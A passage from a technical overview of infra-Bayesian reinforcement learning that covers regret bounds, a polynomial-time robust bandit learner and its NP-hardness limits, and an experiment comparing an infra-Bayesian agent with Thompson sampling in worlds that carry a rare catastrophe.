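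Appel and Kosoy control both errors with an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's predictions fall outside that hypothesis's credal sets, and a separate pessimistic bettor profits when the predictions overstate rewards. The algorithm sets prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep profiting and both errors stay small. With $N$ hypotheses, $\beta$ is $\log(2N/\delta)$, close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating, and $\alpha$ is of order $\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}$.

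For robust MDPs, whose transitions are credal sets, the regret bound over $T$ episodes is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. However, if we adjust for the different reward scaling and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes for $S=10$ states and $A=4$ actions.

### Computation and a first implementation

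Appel and Kosoy do not address their algorithm's running time. Kosoy and Pathak partly fill this gap in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026). They give a polynomial-time learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for linear problems in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball and each hypothesis constrains the average outcome by linear equations.

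The learner summarises the average outcomes it has seen by an ellipsoid. It picks the arm with the best worst-case reward, where outcomes far from the ellipsoid incur a penalty proportional to a parameter $\lambda$. It repeats that arm until the observed average has moved too far from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid to include that average. The learner enlarges the ellipsoid only about $\log T$ times, so the regret is roughly $\lambda\log T + T/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt T$ makes this about $\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a rate of $T^{2/3}$ using blocks of fixed length, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt T$.

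Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex or the ball of arms with a general polytope. Planning is already hard in these cases, because finding the best arm is hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. Posterior sampling is attractive because planning for one sampled MDP is easy, but planning for a credal set is not easy in general. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

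*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presented the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for problems without states. In the main test, two arms succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a reward of $-1{,}000$. The infra-Bayesian agent uses an ordinary prior for which arm is better but considers the worst case over whether the world is risky.

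| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than Thompson sampling does when Thompson sampling starts with a badly wrong prior. But a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior matches the infra-Bayesian agent exactly in the mostly risky worlds, so the advantage comes from not having to choose a prior. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, which corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm at a loss of 0.4 each. It almost always avoids the better arm because it can never rule out a rare catastrophe.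 Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear.
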